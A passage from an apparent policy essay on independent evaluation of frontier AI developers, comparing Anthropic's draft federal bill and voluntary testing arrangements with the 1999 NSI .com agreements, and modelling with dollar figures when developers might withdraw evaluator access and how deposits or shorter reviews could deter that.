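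Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put months-old proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because certain ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that Cimino was offering to fix details without acknowledging the main problem.

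The critics seem right about licensing. Anthropic's June proposal called for at least one "qualified" evaluator, and the word means little if evaluators judge their own qualifications. The draft would also never let Commerce set standards for evaluators, so fixing a weak system would take another act of Congress.

Anthropic has a better case on blocking than its critics allow. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's models off the market without testing them or publishing a reason, and a court would have made the department explain its decision. If judges treat a model's output as protected speech, the government may need clear standards and prompt judicial review anyway.

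But the draft's threshold leaves a gap that Amendment 19 did not, because Commerce could have sued NSI for breaking a term of their agreement even if no disaster was near. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer's refusal to show its evaluator any internal records would not be grounds for blocking the model. Without those records, the evaluator would have a hard time finding the evidence of imminent danger that Commerce would need. A better rule would let a court suspend a release until the evaluator got access, and would give the judge a few days to decide.

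The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also proposed the Great American AI Act. In July, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law (*Congress Should Do Something*). It is possible that neither bill will become the basis for a law. Sources told Gold (2026) that only a Senate bill still in preparation had a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

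### When the owner can withdraw access

Until Congress acts, most evaluators in the United States will depend on access that a developer can end. NSI's conduct shows the danger. For years, anyone had been able to download the .com zone files and look up when a name was first registered. In February and March 1999, shortly before competition began, NSI restricted the downloads and hid the registration dates without the department's consent.

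NSI told the department that it wanted to keep the registration dates from competing registrars to prevent "harassment" of its customers. The dates would also have helped those registrars offer renewals to NSI's customers. After the department objected, NSI temporarily restored some of the access. The November 1999 agreements then required the downloads but did not require NSI's registry to publish the registration dates.

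Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. This is evidence that voluntary access can last, but it doesn't show what a developer would do if it expected a damaging result.

Suppose a year of outside evaluation earns a developer trust worth $20 million, and a damaging report would cost it $200 million. The developer gains from the evaluation as long as it thinks the chance of such a report is below 10 percent. If its in-house team finds signs of a serious flaw and its estimate rises to 30 percent, the expected cost is $60 million, and the developer does better to withdraw. Developers are therefore most likely to end voluntary access when outside evaluators have the most to find.

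Publicity would help discourage developers from withdrawing. If withdrawing openly cost the developer $50 million in lost trust, it would lose less by staying, which would cost it $40 million ($60 million minus the $20 million benefit). Evaluators should therefore insist on the right to announce that a developer has ended their access. METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot, which companies could leave without public notice, lacked this protection.

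### An offer like the one in 1999

The 1999 agreements offered NSI four more years of .com, .net and .org if it sold one of its businesses. A government could similarly offer AI developers lighter duties if they accept evaluation by a separate body. Developers would then know what they gained by accepting. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* observes that the gain is unclear under the June order.

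Suppose a law required 60 days of government review before every frontier release, but a developer could cut this to 20 days by accepting an evaluator that someone else assigned, with guaranteed access for four years. If each day of earlier sales were worth $3 million and the developer released two models a year, the offer would be worth $240 million a year (40 days × 2 × $3 million), far more than the $6 million annual cost of testing in the earlier example. Even if the evaluator's findings delayed one release by 30 days, at a cost of $90 million, the developer would still gain much more than it lost.

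The shorter review should depend on the evaluator's access and independence, not on a favourable report, since rewarding good results would again put pressure on the evaluator to be lenient. A developer that cuts off access should lose the shorter review automatically, so that the government doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. The developer should keep any duties that evaluation doesn't replace, such as reporting accidents and guarding the weights. The offer also shouldn't include immunity from lawsuits.

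No federal law yet imposes a review that Congress or an agency could offer to shorten, so they would have to create a new duty along with the offer. Europe is closer to being able to make such an offer, because the Commission could promise to demand documents less often from developers that accepted continuous evaluation by a body the Commission had chosen.

A developer could also bind itself without a new law by signing a four-year access contract and depositing $100 million with a neutral party. It would forfeit the deposit if it ended the contract early without an arbitrator's consent. Even without counting the trust it would lose by leaving, the developer in the example would then stay unless it thought a damaging report was more than 60 percent likely.

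Either arrangement needs protection against renegotiation, which ended the 1999 offer in 2001. A law could require long notice before any agency waived the conditions, and a contract could let the evaluator veto changes to its own access.
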